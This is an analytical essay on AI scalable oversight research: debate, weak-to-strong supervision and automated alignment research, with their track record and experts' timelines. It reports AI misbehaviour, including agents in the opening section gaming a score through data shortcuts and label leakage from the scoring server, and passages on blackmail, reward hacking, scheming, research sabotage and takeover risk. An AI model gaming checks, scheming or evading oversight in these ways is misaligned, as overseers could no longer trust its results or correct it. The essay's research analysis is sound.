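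The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Some exploited accidental patterns in the data, such as the most common answer to a mathematics problem usually being right. Others kept lucky training runs, used the scoring server to work out correct labels, or ran the programs they were supposed to judge. The researchers had tried to make the tasks hard to game but had not predicted these tricks. When they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Anthropic was able to detect and disqualify these entries because people still understood what the agents had done.

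### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

Wen, Qiu and colleagues then tried one of the discovered methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. The best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Accounts of the trial differ on which method it tested. Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both describe it as the agents' best method, but the technical report identifies it as EM posterior, which scored 78%. Anthropic has not reported trying the 97% method in production, so the trial does not show that it fails there. The result is also hard to convert into a PGR because Wen, Qiu and colleagues report the gain but not the size of the gap. A half-point gain would be a PGR of 25% if the gap were two points, but 2.5% if it were twenty.

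They think the pretrained model's preferences were too weak to correct the labels. They had asked it to choose A or B in a single word, without reasoning first, and they suspect better questioning would have brought out stronger preferences. The method's arithmetic supports the explanation about weak preferences, since a student without a clear preference barely changes the teacher's label.

The earlier work on unsupervised elicitation supports the second part. On its benchmarks, models often did no better than chance when they answered without examples, but once they could compare each case with others, they performed nearly as well as they did with correct labels. The pretrained version of the same Claude model also produced labels good enough to train a competitive assistant. A model's weak preference on a question asked without examples is therefore poor evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

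But the two projects used different data. The production preferences may depend partly on choices specific to Anthropic that a pretrained model would not be expected to share. If so, the problem would resemble the poems about the sun, and better questioning would not help. Anthropic could tell these explanations apart by letting the model reason before it chooses, or by showing it labelled examples, and then measuring both its preferences and the final gain. If the preferences became clear and accurate but the gain stayed near zero, the method would be at fault.

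No one appears to have published a later production test of the April methods by early December 2026. In an August follow-up, Anthropic had a weaker Claude model devise training for a stronger one, which tests the weaker model as a researcher rather than as a source of labels.

### When a high score would count as evidence

PGR rose from 23% to 97% in five days because the agents could measure their progress at every step. They never saw the correct labels directly, except where they cheated, but they could use the score to find out which of their many ideas worked. In the real problem, the overseer has no correct labels to score ideas against, so methods could not be found by this kind of search.

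Anthropic accepts that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation. It hopes that methods found this way will generalise well enough to train AI researchers to evaluate less clear-cut work, such as the scope of a research project. This intermediate payoff could come soon if the methods transferred, because agents can produce new ones quickly. But a fast search doesn't make transfer more likely, and a longer search against one score could produce methods that fit that score more closely but work less well on other tasks.

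A stronger test would use human teachers, fix the method in advance, and allow a single attempt on a new task, with the correct labels hidden until the end. Burns and colleagues suggest checking whether results stay similar when, for example, eight- or nine-year-olds supervise today's strongest models. A version closer to the intended use would ask non-specialists which of two research plans is sounder, train a strong model on their answers, and compare its choices with those of specialists or with how the research turned out. Some of the non-specialists' mistakes should follow a known pattern, so the experimenters can see whether the model corrects the pattern or learns it.

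The experimenters should also train an assistant against the resulting reward model, as Wen, Ankner and colleagues did, to check for reward hacking. Finally, developers need to know whether a method's PGR on small open models predicts its gain in these more expensive trials. One trial of one method, with a gain too small to distinguish from noise, cannot show this. If the methods with the highest PGR also brought the largest gains in several such trials, developers could reasonably use the small models to choose among methods.

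## The record since 2018: deadlines, plans and use in production

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in May 2018. In August 2026, eight years and three months later, Google DeepMind published the first experiment in which debate training clearly held off reward hacking. Weak-to-strong supervision progressed faster. Two years and four months after OpenAI proposed it, Anthropic reported trying a method derived from it in a production training system, though without a measurable gain.

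| Date | Milestone | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Irving and colleagues propose debate | |
| October 2018 | Christiano and colleagues propose amplification and test it on toy problems | |
| 2020 | Barnes and Christiano report on debates between people | Over 2 years after debate |
| 2022 | Parrish and colleagues run the first controlled debate trials with human judges | 4 years after debate |
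| July 2023 | OpenAI founds its Superalignment team | |
| Late 2023 | Michael and colleagues test GPT-4 as a debater, and Radhakrishnan trains debaters at Anthropic | 5½ years after debate |
| December 2023 | Burns and colleagues propose weak-to-strong supervision | |
| May 2024 | OpenAI dissolves the Superalignment team | 10 months after founding it |
| September 2024 | Arnesen, Rein and Michael report that debate training improves a judge's accuracy | 6 years and 4 months after debate |
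| April 2026 | Anthropic reports a weak-to-strong trial on Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 years and 4 months after weak-to-strong supervision |
| August 2026 | Google DeepMind reports that debate training improves a model's own answers | 8 years and 3 months after debate |

The eight-year figure depends on which result counts as the first. The DeepMind team claims only to be the first to train all of a capable model's parameters, on problems it had not already mostly mastered, and improve on a single-player baseline. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* treats the experiment by Wells and colleagues, which also improved answers, as concurrent work. If any trained debater counts, the first result dates from 2023, though neither that date nor the later one marks the start of routine use.

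### What slowed the work

For the first five years, the main obstacle was that models could not argue. OpenAI released its first GPT model a month after the debate paper appeared, and it was far from able to defend a claim against an opponent. Barnes and Christiano, Ought, and Parrish and colleagues therefore had people write the arguments. In 2023, GPT-4's debates still helped judges no more than its consultancies did, and the first clear gains with model debaters came in 2024. This obstacle is now largely gone, so the pace of progress before 2023 is a poor guide to the future pace.

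Human trials were also slow and expensive. Michael and colleagues spent many months collecting 250 judgements of human debates and consultancies. Using models as judges avoided these problems, but none of the 2026 training experiments used human verdicts, which left a gap in the evidence.

The field also had so few researchers that a few resignations can interrupt a whole line of research, although it is hard to say how much this delayed progress. The Superalignment team had about 25 people when it closed, and debate and weak-to-strong supervision were only part of its work. Fortune (2024) listed Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu among the people who had left OpenAI by August 2024. Burns and Kirchner had worked on the weak-to-strong paper, and Wu had led the work on summarising books.

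A fourth cause, which persists, is that developers have had little need for the methods. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues called them mostly unnecessary. Jan Leike, who has worked on scalable oversight at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026 that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because they could read and understand what models produce. Debate training also has drawbacks besides the computing power it requires. The DeepMind team report that it complicates the software and makes training harder in general. Alice and Bob may interfere with each other's learning when they share one set of weights, and giving each its own would double the memory required. A developer who can still supervise a model by simpler means has little reason to accept these drawbacks.

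### The four-year goal

The best-known deadline in the field is in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. Success would require evidence that convinced both machine-learning researchers and the safety community.

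The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, train it with the help of scalable oversight and research on generalisation, and have it work on aligning superintelligence. In Filan's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a podcast interview from the same month, Leike put the deadline at mid-2027 and listed debate and amplification as typical forms of scalable oversight. He expected the eventual solution for superintelligence to look quite different from current methods, and hoped it might include formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system has some property. The plan therefore needed debate to help supervise the automated researcher, but did not require that a person be able to judge a debate between superintelligences in 2027.

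OpenAI closed the team 317 days into the four years. Sutskever and Leike left that week. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said it would integrate the work more deeply into its other research teams. Leike complained publicly that safety had come second to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to its promised share and that executives routinely turned down its requests for extra capacity. One of them said OpenAI had never settled how to count the 20%, which could have meant 5% a year or almost nothing until the fourth year. Kahn also reported that the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. OpenAI's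 leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, then described an approach that relied more on testing models under development and less on theory about future ones.

The mid-2027 deadline is about seven months away. Leike described the problem as unsolved in January 2026, and nobody has since produced a solution that meets OpenAI's test. The team ended because of resignations and a dispute over resources, not a failed experiment, so its end is weak evidence about debate or weak-to-strong supervision. It is better evidence that a plan that needs a company to protect a large research budget for four years can fail in the first year, whatever the merits of the research.

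### Anthropic's work on fuzzy tasks

Leike's post also contains a negative result that bears more directly on the methods. Anthropic's scalable oversight research focused on hard fuzzy tasks for "a good chunk of 2025" and made little progress. Leike doesn't know why, but his best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which Anthropic has labels "don't actually benefit from reasoning", so its techniques had nothing to improve.

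The guess is plausible because most of these methods work by giving the judge reasons. If the labels record which of two poems readers preferred, a reader's choice may come from an immediate reaction, in which case a page of critique will not help a judge predict it. Careful argument should help a lot in judging whether a proposed experiment can distinguish two hypotheses. But reliable labels for such questions are scarce, because experts have to work out each answer and may then disagree. Researchers who pick fuzzy tasks by the availability of labels could easily end up with the ones where debate helps least.

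A less comfortable explanation is that the methods fail on fuzzy tasks because judges cannot check the arguments they hear. To test this against Leike's guess, Anthropic could find labelled tasks on which a model does better when it reasons at length than when it answers immediately, then try the methods on them. Old research proposals whose results are now known might qualify. If the methods still brought no gain on these tasks, Leike's guess would be wrong.

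He gives no figures and doesn't name the techniques, so we can't tell whether debate was among them. Even so, this is one of the few public reports of a sustained attempt at the kind of task the methods are meant for, and the company had strong models and good reason to want success. The report should lower expectations of a near-term payoff on such tasks.

### What companies report using

AI feedback is in production use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI relies on automated checks for part of the reward when it trains models to write code. Anthropic used model-generated data for reward modelling, along with other new training data, to stop its agents from taking harmful actions such as blackmail. Leike reports that the rate of such actions fell to essentially zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also trains its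 models on a long description of the character it wants them to have. In *Claude's Constitution*, it calls this description crucial to the training process.

People still take part in the process. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. A method that made each human verdict more accurate would therefore still have many verdicts to improve.

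Critic models have come into use less directly than OpenAI first planned. In June 2024, OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* announced that the company was starting to build models like CriticGPT into the process by which people rate ChatGPT's answers. Seventeen months later, Trębacz and colleagues wrote that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". They don't discuss whether OpenAI's raters ever used it.

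CriticGPT's successor reviews code and can search a whole repository and run the program, so it could trace a leak like the hospital's across several files, which CriticGPT could not. OpenAI runs it on every internal pull request (a programmer's proposed change to the main code). By October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 external pull requests a day.

To decide which comments are worth showing, Trębacz and colleagues weigh the benefit of a correct one against the nuisance of a wrong one:

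$$P(\text{correct}) \times \text{cost saved} - \text{cost of checking} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times \text{cost of a false alarm}$$

If a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another twenty, a comment is worth showing only if it has at least a 31% chance of being right. The reviewer is set up to miss some bugs so that programmers don't learn to ignore it. DeepMind's Bob was rewarded for every rejection, so it had no similar incentive to hold back.

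Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This suggests the comments were useful but doesn't measure their accuracy, because authors may also follow bad advice. Trębacz and colleagues saw fewer bug fixes after changes were merged, though they give no figures or control group. One comparison tests whether the reviewer is less critical of code from the same underlying model. Authors acted on 46% of comments on code written entirely by the model, compared with 53% for code written by people. OpenAI interprets this as similar effectiveness. However, when the reviewer had less time to think, its ability to find known bugs declined faster on the model's code than on human code, so the question is worth testing further.

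*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz's talk about the same system, rightly presents it as scalable oversight in practice. The system shows one critique to a person who can check it, which is the arrangement with the best experimental support, and it is the clearest documented near-term benefit of any method related to debate. But it is not debate. No one reports rewarding the reviewer for defeating the writer, and OpenAI deliberately keeps the reviewer separate from the checks used in training. False alarms are acceptable in those checks, but a model trained to satisfy the reviewer might learn an overcautious style that frustrates users.

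Automated auditing at Anthropic loosely resembles debate too, since one model tries to draw another into bad behaviour and a third judges the transcript. But the audited model is not arguing for an answer, and the judge assesses its conduct rather than choosing between two cases. Leike calls this auditing the best available measure of how aligned a model is. Agents that delegate to copies of themselves also loosely resemble amplification.

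No company has reported using debate training or weak-to-strong supervision to produce a released model. DeepMind's debate training was only an experiment. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 has a few paragraphs on training, which mention the constitution and paid workers who choose between answers. They don't mention either method or explain how Anthropic turns feedback into rewards.

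Such omissions prove little, since companies keep much of their training secret. Even DeepMind's paper on debate relies on an unpublished training algorithm and data set. Debate was probably not used in Gemini before that paper, because researchers at the same company would be unlikely to present a two-point gain in mathematics as a first if debate had already improved a product. The public documents don't show whether other developers have used debate in their products.

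### Who checks a proof that nobody can read

People often argue that debate will pay off late because developers will need it once AI systems produce work that people cannot check. AI systems have already begun to produce such work in mathematics. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that the proof ran to 17.4 million lines. At five seconds a line, one person would need about twelve working years to read it.

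Nobody had to read the proof, because it was written in Lean, a language in which software checks every step against fixed logical rules. People only have to trust the small core of that software and read the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses, to be sure that Lean checked what they meant. Anthropic later used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, which would take under three weeks to read at the same speed, but this didn't make the proof more certain.

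Without such software, mathematicians depend on expert referees, who struggle to check very long proofs. In 1998, Thomas Hales submitted a computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees spent years on it and reported being 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project, completed in 2014, to put the whole proof into a form that software could check. With AI, this kind of translation takes far less work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model did it for Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

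Software checks proofs better than debate does, because it doesn't need an opponent able to find the flaw, and it won't miss an error just because the argument is long. Brown-Cohen and colleagues partly accepted this when they suggested machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims.

So when people cannot check an AI's work themselves, they will need debate only if no easier check exists. Automatic checks also provide a training signal that is hard to game, which is probably one reason AI has advanced so fast in mathematics. If superhuman ability tends to appear first where such checks exist, the most impressive results may come from the fields that need debate least, and demand for debate could come much later than those results.

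Some demand would remain even where formal proof is possible. The hospital could ask for a proof that its program never sends patient records outside the network, but someone would first have to define "patient record". If the definition covered only files from the patient database, the program could meet it and still leak whatever record was open through its crash reports. An opponent like Bob, rewarded for finding a leak that the definition allows, would be useful. The overseer could judge his objection in an afternoon, because the definition is much shorter than the program.

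Fewer parts of research can be checked this way. A reader of Leike's post objected that even a well-defined research task involves dozens of fuzzy choices, such as what to plot and which patterns are interesting enough to report, so a supervisor cannot isolate the judgement and check it separately. Lean can confirm that a theorem about a training method follows from its assumptions, but not that those assumptions describe the model a company is about to train. To answer that kind of question, Anthropic would have needed its work on fuzzy tasks to succeed.

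## When researchers expect the payoff

Hardly any experiments have tried these methods on research that people struggle to judge, so beliefs about when they will pay off depend heavily on the opinions of the researchers who work on them. Several of those researchers helped create the methods. Irving and Christiano co-wrote the debate paper, Christiano and Buck Shlegeris co-wrote the amplification paper, and Leike co-led the OpenAI team whose plan relied on scalable oversight. They disagree about when the methods will help, and some of them now expect fairly little.

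### Better rewards for current models

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, has said informally that he wants debate to provide a reward that the model cannot hack. He hopes this will make misalignment less likely, especially reward hacking and probably also *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues a goal of its own. Developers could also run new debates after training to check actions that look suspicious.

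Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that people should distinguish between the different reasons for wanting better rewards. He agreed that bad rewards make a model more likely to become misaligned in some general way, such as scheming, but he didn't expect the effect to be overwhelming. He also doubted that a model would cause a catastrophe just by exploiting a flawed reward, because developers would probably have had some warning from earlier models that exploited similar flaws with bad but survivable results. Shlegeris thinks the most important reason to work on scalable oversight is that a model trained on a flawed reward is less useful than it could have been.

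In the hospital example, a model trained on hurried reviewers' verdicts might learn to write programs with leaks that the reviewers miss. If Shlegeris is right, the hospital would discover this from the first few leaks. Debate training would then be worthwhile if it made the programs leak less.

Shah accepted the distinction but weighed the reasons differently. He was unsure how much bad rewards contribute to scheming and thought the effect could be large. He agreed that harm from an exploited reward would not be a surprise, but said he didn't expect scheming to be one either. He also wanted more useful models for a safety reason. If debate lets a smaller model do the work of a larger one, developers can use the smaller one, which he thought was less likely to scheme.

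Shah and Shlegeris also disagreed about whether debate could help train monitors, models that watch other models for dangerous actions. Shlegeris pointed out that dangerous actions are rare, so developers have to create artificial examples, which they can label correctly without debate. Shah answered that a model trained through debate to reason well in general might rely less on quirks of the artificial examples. Debate might also reveal that some supposedly dangerous examples were harmless. Shah suspected that the disagreement came down to research taste. He is more willing than Shlegeris to back a technique with a broad argument behind it but no compelling application yet, because he expects researchers to find better applications later.

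Some evidence from Anthropic supports Shah's concern about the link between bad rewards and scheming. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) reports that reward hacking in production training environments has led to egregious misalignment more generally. But Hubinger adds that this misalignment has so far been easy to detect, partly because the models state their bad reasons when they reason in writing. Researchers have also found easier ways to reduce it, such as inoculation prompting, which involves telling the model during training that a shortcut is acceptable, so that taking it doesn't teach the model to misbehave elsewhere. If a few lines in a prompt prevent most of the damage, the effort of debate training is harder to justify on these grounds.

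If usefulness is the main benefit, debate has to compete with everything else that makes models more useful. Few developers will add a second player to their training systems for a two-point gain in competition mathematics, as in the DeepMind experiment. A company could at least settle this dispute soon by training two research assistants at equal cost, one of them through debate, and seeing whose work experts prefer after checking it carefully.

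### Long enough to automate alignment research

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike argues that people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it well, rather than align superintelligence themselves. They will be able to understand its work because it is in their own field. If people can work out how to align superintelligence, a model that matches them can too. On this view, debate only has to help while the model is at about the level of its overseers.

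Leike thinks this plan can work despite Anthropic's lack of progress on hard fuzzy tasks, which seems to be a serious problem because alignment research is itself such a task. Researchers can already score parts of the work, for example with PGR for weak-to-strong methods and automated audits for the behaviour of finished models. A model that lacks good research taste could try many ideas, including unpromising ones, filter the results and replicate the most interesting ones several times.

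He adds that he and his colleagues spend only a very small part of their alignment research time on decisions based on taste. But one bad decision about what to study can still waste months of well-executed work. His evidence that models are close to human level shows more clearly that they are useful than that they can be trusted. In an informal poll in late 2025, alignment managers at Anthropic said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

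Carlsmith defends a similar plan in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. He takes from Leike the term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) for AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as top human experts. An aligned superintelligence would meet that description, so an alignment MVP can't be harder to build. Anyone who thinks people could align a superintelligence unaided should therefore think people could also build an MVP and finish the job with its help. The MVP may be achievable even if people could never have aligned a superintelligence alone.

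The argument shows that the indirect route is at least as promising as the direct one, but not that either will work. Carlsmith lists several ways the indirect route could fail. A capable model may scheme and sabotage the research. Alignment is a young field, with little good work to train on and few experts to give feedback. Companies may not invest enough, or there may be too little time left even after an MVP exists.

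Carlsmith pays most attention to the difficulty of judging research from models that are *not* scheming. When people evaluate a colleague's paper, they usually also know that the colleague was trying to get it right. They have less evidence of this for an AI system, so they have to rely more on the paper itself, and debate could help them assess it more accurately. Because people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science, Carlsmith wants AI systems to do a lot of empirical research first, including work on scalable oversight, and then use the results to help evaluate conceptual research. Improving debate would then be one of the first jobs for automated researchers, and its main benefit would come when they moved on to conceptual work.

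*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, partly supports the empirical half of this plan. It studied ten common failures in small open models, such as deception, reward hacking and flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 searched in parallel for a training method to reduce it. They read the literature, wrote and ran the training code, and received a score for each attempt. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and a search could last up to 48 hours.

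The score combined three to five safety benchmarks. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the distance to a perfect score that the method had closed, then took the geometric mean:

$$\text{score} = \left(\prod_{b=1}^{n} \frac{\text{result}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}\right)^{1/n}$$

With two benchmarks, a method that closes 90% of the distance on one and 10% on the other scores √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30%, although the ordinary average is 50%. A method that leaves either benchmark unchanged scores zero. This scoring made it hard for the agents to succeed by overfitting to one benchmark. The agents also could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a method failed if it significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

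For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people had proposed one. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

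Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's abilities, which suggests that a single untested attempt is a poor measure of what a researcher can do.

The larger limitation is that Chen and colleagues deliberately picked failures with public benchmarks, so that success would not depend on fallible human judgement. They contrast these with harder problems such as scalable oversight. The study supports Leike's claim that models can do useful alignment research where researchers can measure progress. But the agents succeeded without debate, which suggests that debate isn't needed for this part of the plan.

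### Mistakes that look like good research

Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving respond to plans of this kind in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. Under such a plan, one generation of agents helps researchers estimate the probability that the next is safe to use. If that probability is high enough, developers deploy the new generation and repeat the process. They assume for the sake of argument that no model is scheming, but argue that the estimate could be badly wrong even if every agent does its best by the standards it learned in training.

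Part of the trouble is that developers cannot directly measure what a dangerous model would do with a chance to cause serious harm, because giving it that chance would be unsafe. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and someone has to judge how much these reveal about the real system. This task is fuzzy, and human judgement on it may be consistently wrong.

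Someone must also combine the results. Suppose ten tests each have a 10% chance of failing to detect a scheming model. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. But suppose half of each test's risk comes from the same cause, perhaps that the model recognises when someone is testing it. That cause then has a 5% chance of making all ten tests fail at once, so the overall risk is about one in twenty. Each test is as reliable as before, so a reviewer who checked them one by one might find nothing wrong.

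Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI. Agents built from the same model have the same weights and training data. They may also produce far more studies, which would make it harder to trace what the studies have in common. They will also make some mistakes that human reviewers don't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

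In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through a medium called the aether, and physicists gave up the idea after experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Alignment researchers may not have the chance to correct an overconfident safety estimate, because they could discover the error by deploying a dangerous system.

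Bowkis and colleagues write that debate and recursive reward modelling "may not work" here, because neither has a good way to combine correlated evidence. A debate follows one disputed point until a judge can settle it, and each of the ten tests in the example might survive that scrutiny. Bob could object that all ten depend on the model not recognising that it is being tested, and a judge could confirm this. But the judge would also have to decide whether the shared weakness adds a risk of 5% or 0.05%, and no quotation from the studies would settle that.

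The paper challenges current protocols more than it rejects debate. Buhl, Pfau and Irving had also worked on the safety case based on debate, and the paper still lists scalable oversight as one of two leading ways to train agents for such tasks. The other is to train on easier tasks and rely on generalisation to the hard ones, where nobody can check it directly.

The objection seems to undermine the comfort Leike takes from being able to read the research. A supervisor can understand every paper and still misjudge how far they all rest on one assumption. Leike could reply that developers can use models from several companies and have people replicate the most important results. This would help if the models' errors differ, but the nine model judges in an earlier study made many of the same mistakes. Researchers could measure how much the errors still overlap by planting one shared flaw in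 a collection of studies and asking separate teams of people and agents to estimate the overall risk.

Hubinger supports automating alignment research but thinks people must keep working on its hardest parts, because otherwise they won't know exactly what they want the AI agents to do or how well the agents are doing it. Making the agents trustworthy may also require solving some of those hard problems first.

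### Theory for systems beyond human level

If developers can't rely on trial and error, they need to know in advance when a method will work. This is the strongest reason to do the kind of theoretical work Irving pursues. Experiments with current models can give false reassurance. Irving thinks oversight experiments since the original work on obfuscated arguments have been too underpowered to detect the problem. He wants more experiments with human participants and datasets designed to reveal such arguments. Theory can help researchers design these experiments by specifying which properties an argument needs, and therefore what to measure.

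The prover-estimator protocol needs stable arguments, but many problems can be made to look stable by rewriting them in an algebraic form that supplies plenty of independent evidence for each claim. Irving calls this a silly trick, and the protocol excludes it by also requiring that Alice know how to answer the claims correctly. A dataset that tested only stability could therefore give a misleadingly good result.

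Irving, one of debate's inventors, is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation that describes its work as "a portfolio of ASI safety bets" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). So he isn't relying on debate alone, which is sensible when no single method is secure.

The main argument against this approach is that theory may take too long. Five years passed between Barnes and Christiano's report on obfuscated arguments and the prover-estimator protocol. At that pace, superintelligence could arrive before the next major advance. AI systems might speed up the mathematics considerably, but they may help less with the fuzzy question of whether real arguments about AI safety meet the theorems' conditions.

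### Doubts that any version will be enough

Yudkowsky and Irving debated these questions for 90 minutes in August 2026 at ILIAD III, an alignment conference. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), a record posted on the forum LessWrong, they began by taking turns stating beliefs the other might reject. Each raised or lowered a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky said that current human institutions, or anything close to them, probably could not align superintelligence. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

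Yudkowsky's claim is about institutions as well as techniques, so a better debate protocol alone would not refute it. Companies would also have to use the protocol correctly, under competitive pressure, and stop when it gave a bad result. OpenAI's failure to give its Superalignment team the promised computing power supports his claim. But one company's failure doesn't show that no existing institution could do better.

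*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement that Yudkowsky co-wrote, predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. It also points out that, within a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. If alignment research followed the same course, models might be at about human level in it for only a few months. Any method that needs such models would have to produce most of its benefit in that time.

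Go may be a poor guide, because research draws on many abilities that need not improve together. A model can write better code than its overseers and still choose worse experiments. Leike expects a fairly continuous transition for this sort of reason, with safeguards changing step by step along with the models. But gradual progress can still be fast, so his argument is little help in estimating how long the period will last.

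Joe Collman, another alignment researcher, leaves open whether debate can help automate alignment research safely. His main concern is that nobody will know when debate is about to fail. He expects that systems too weak to cause a catastrophe will also be too weak to speed up the most important alignment research more than tenfold, so developers will be under pressure to build stronger ones. They will need to know how far they can trust their oversight, and Collman knows of no research likely to tell them. He also knows of no good argument that dangerous abilities are very unlikely to appear suddenly. He concedes that other methods may be no better than debate in these respects.

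One reply was that debate is probably good enough against schemers slightly smarter than people, as long as individual mistakes are survivable and training explores enough strategies. Under those conditions, training would push a schemer to be as convincing as possible on most questions. Researchers could test this by training models to sabotage research in a field similar to alignment and checking whether overseers catch them. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026), an early study of a related question, found that debate gave a model judge little or no help in detecting sabotaged AI safety research.

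Even a good result would leave Collman's question open, because it would apply only to saboteurs that researchers know how to build. His disagreement with Shlegeris is partly about whether problems show up gradually. Shlegeris expects weaker models to reveal flaws in the reward before stronger ones can exploit them disastrously, while Collman thinks sudden changes are uncommon but do happen. If Shlegeris is right, developers can use debate until they see it beginning to fail, but if Collman is right, they may need to stop earlier, with no clear sign of when.

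### How much time is left

Christiano expects the useful period to be limited. In a November 2026 interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow down, and the risk of an AI takeover in that year at closer to 10% than to 1%. He was speaking as a private citizen, though he had recently joined OpenAI's board. In Patel's summary, Christiano thinks that better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few model generations, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution while AI research is speeding up.

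Better graders could include judges assisted by debate, so Christiano's view allows for a near-term payoff and perhaps an intermediate one. But if superintelligence might be a year away, "a few model generations" may be a short time. The two payoffs could then arrive almost together, with developers relying on a new grading method for important alignment research soon after they first use it in training.

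Forecasters disagree about how likely it is that an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI progress, will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%, and Ege Erdil puts it at around 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

These figures give a rough idea of what long research projects are worth. Suppose a theory of debate will be ready at the end of 2028 and is useless if the explosion comes first. It has about an 80% chance of arriving in time on Erdil's estimate and less than a 50% chance on Kokotajlo's. The project's expected value is therefore at least three eighths lower on Kokotajlo's estimate than on Erdil's. That is a large difference, but uncertainty about whether the theory will work at all may matter more.

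Short timelines leave less time for a near-term gain to accumulate, but developers can get that gain with existing methods, such as having a capable judge read a single critique. Short timelines also make an intermediate payoff more urgent, because there is less time to develop and test the method before AI systems do most of the research. A company that waits until it needs debate may have to trust it without much experience of how it fails.

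The long-term payoff shrinks most if people have to finish the theory themselves. Starting the work may still help them, since automated researchers would then inherit clear definitions and a list of open problems. This is also partly why Hubinger wants people to keep working on the hard parts. With longer timelines, theorists could finish more of the work and experimenters could test it before anyone depended on it.

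The time available also depends partly on whether AI companies choose to slow down. Christiano wants them to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their model weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, someone could steal the technology and make it much harder to slow down later. Carlsmith also considers restraint extremely important because even an alignment MVP needs time to work. A delay would add little to what debate can do for today's models, but it could determine whether the intermediate and long-term payoffs come early enough to matter.

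Few of these researchers have said exactly what would change their minds, so the last column of this table lists results that should, given their arguments.

| View | Held by | Fact it depends on | Result that should change the holder's mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate mainly makes current models more useful | Shlegeris | Weaker models reveal flaws in the reward before stronger ones can exploit them disastrously | A model does serious harm by exploiting its reward, with no similar behaviour in earlier models |
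| Better rewards may also reduce scheming | Shah | Bad rewards contribute substantially to scheming | Models trained on flawed and on accurate rewards scheme equally often |
| Oversight only has to last until AI can do alignment research | Leike | People can understand and judge research at their own level | Experts who understand the research still approve seriously flawed safety estimates |
| Empirical research should come first | Carlsmith | Automated empirical work improves the evaluation of conceptual work | Years' worth of automated experiments leave experts no better at judging conceptual arguments |
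| Automated alignment research needs better oversight than current protocols provide | Bowkis and colleagues | Errors in AI research are correlated and hard to find | Overseers using an existing protocol estimate risk accurately when many studies share a hidden flaw |
| Theory can help with superintelligence | Irving | Real arguments can meet the theorems' conditions, and training can find good strategies | Important safety arguments remain unstable however debaters split them |
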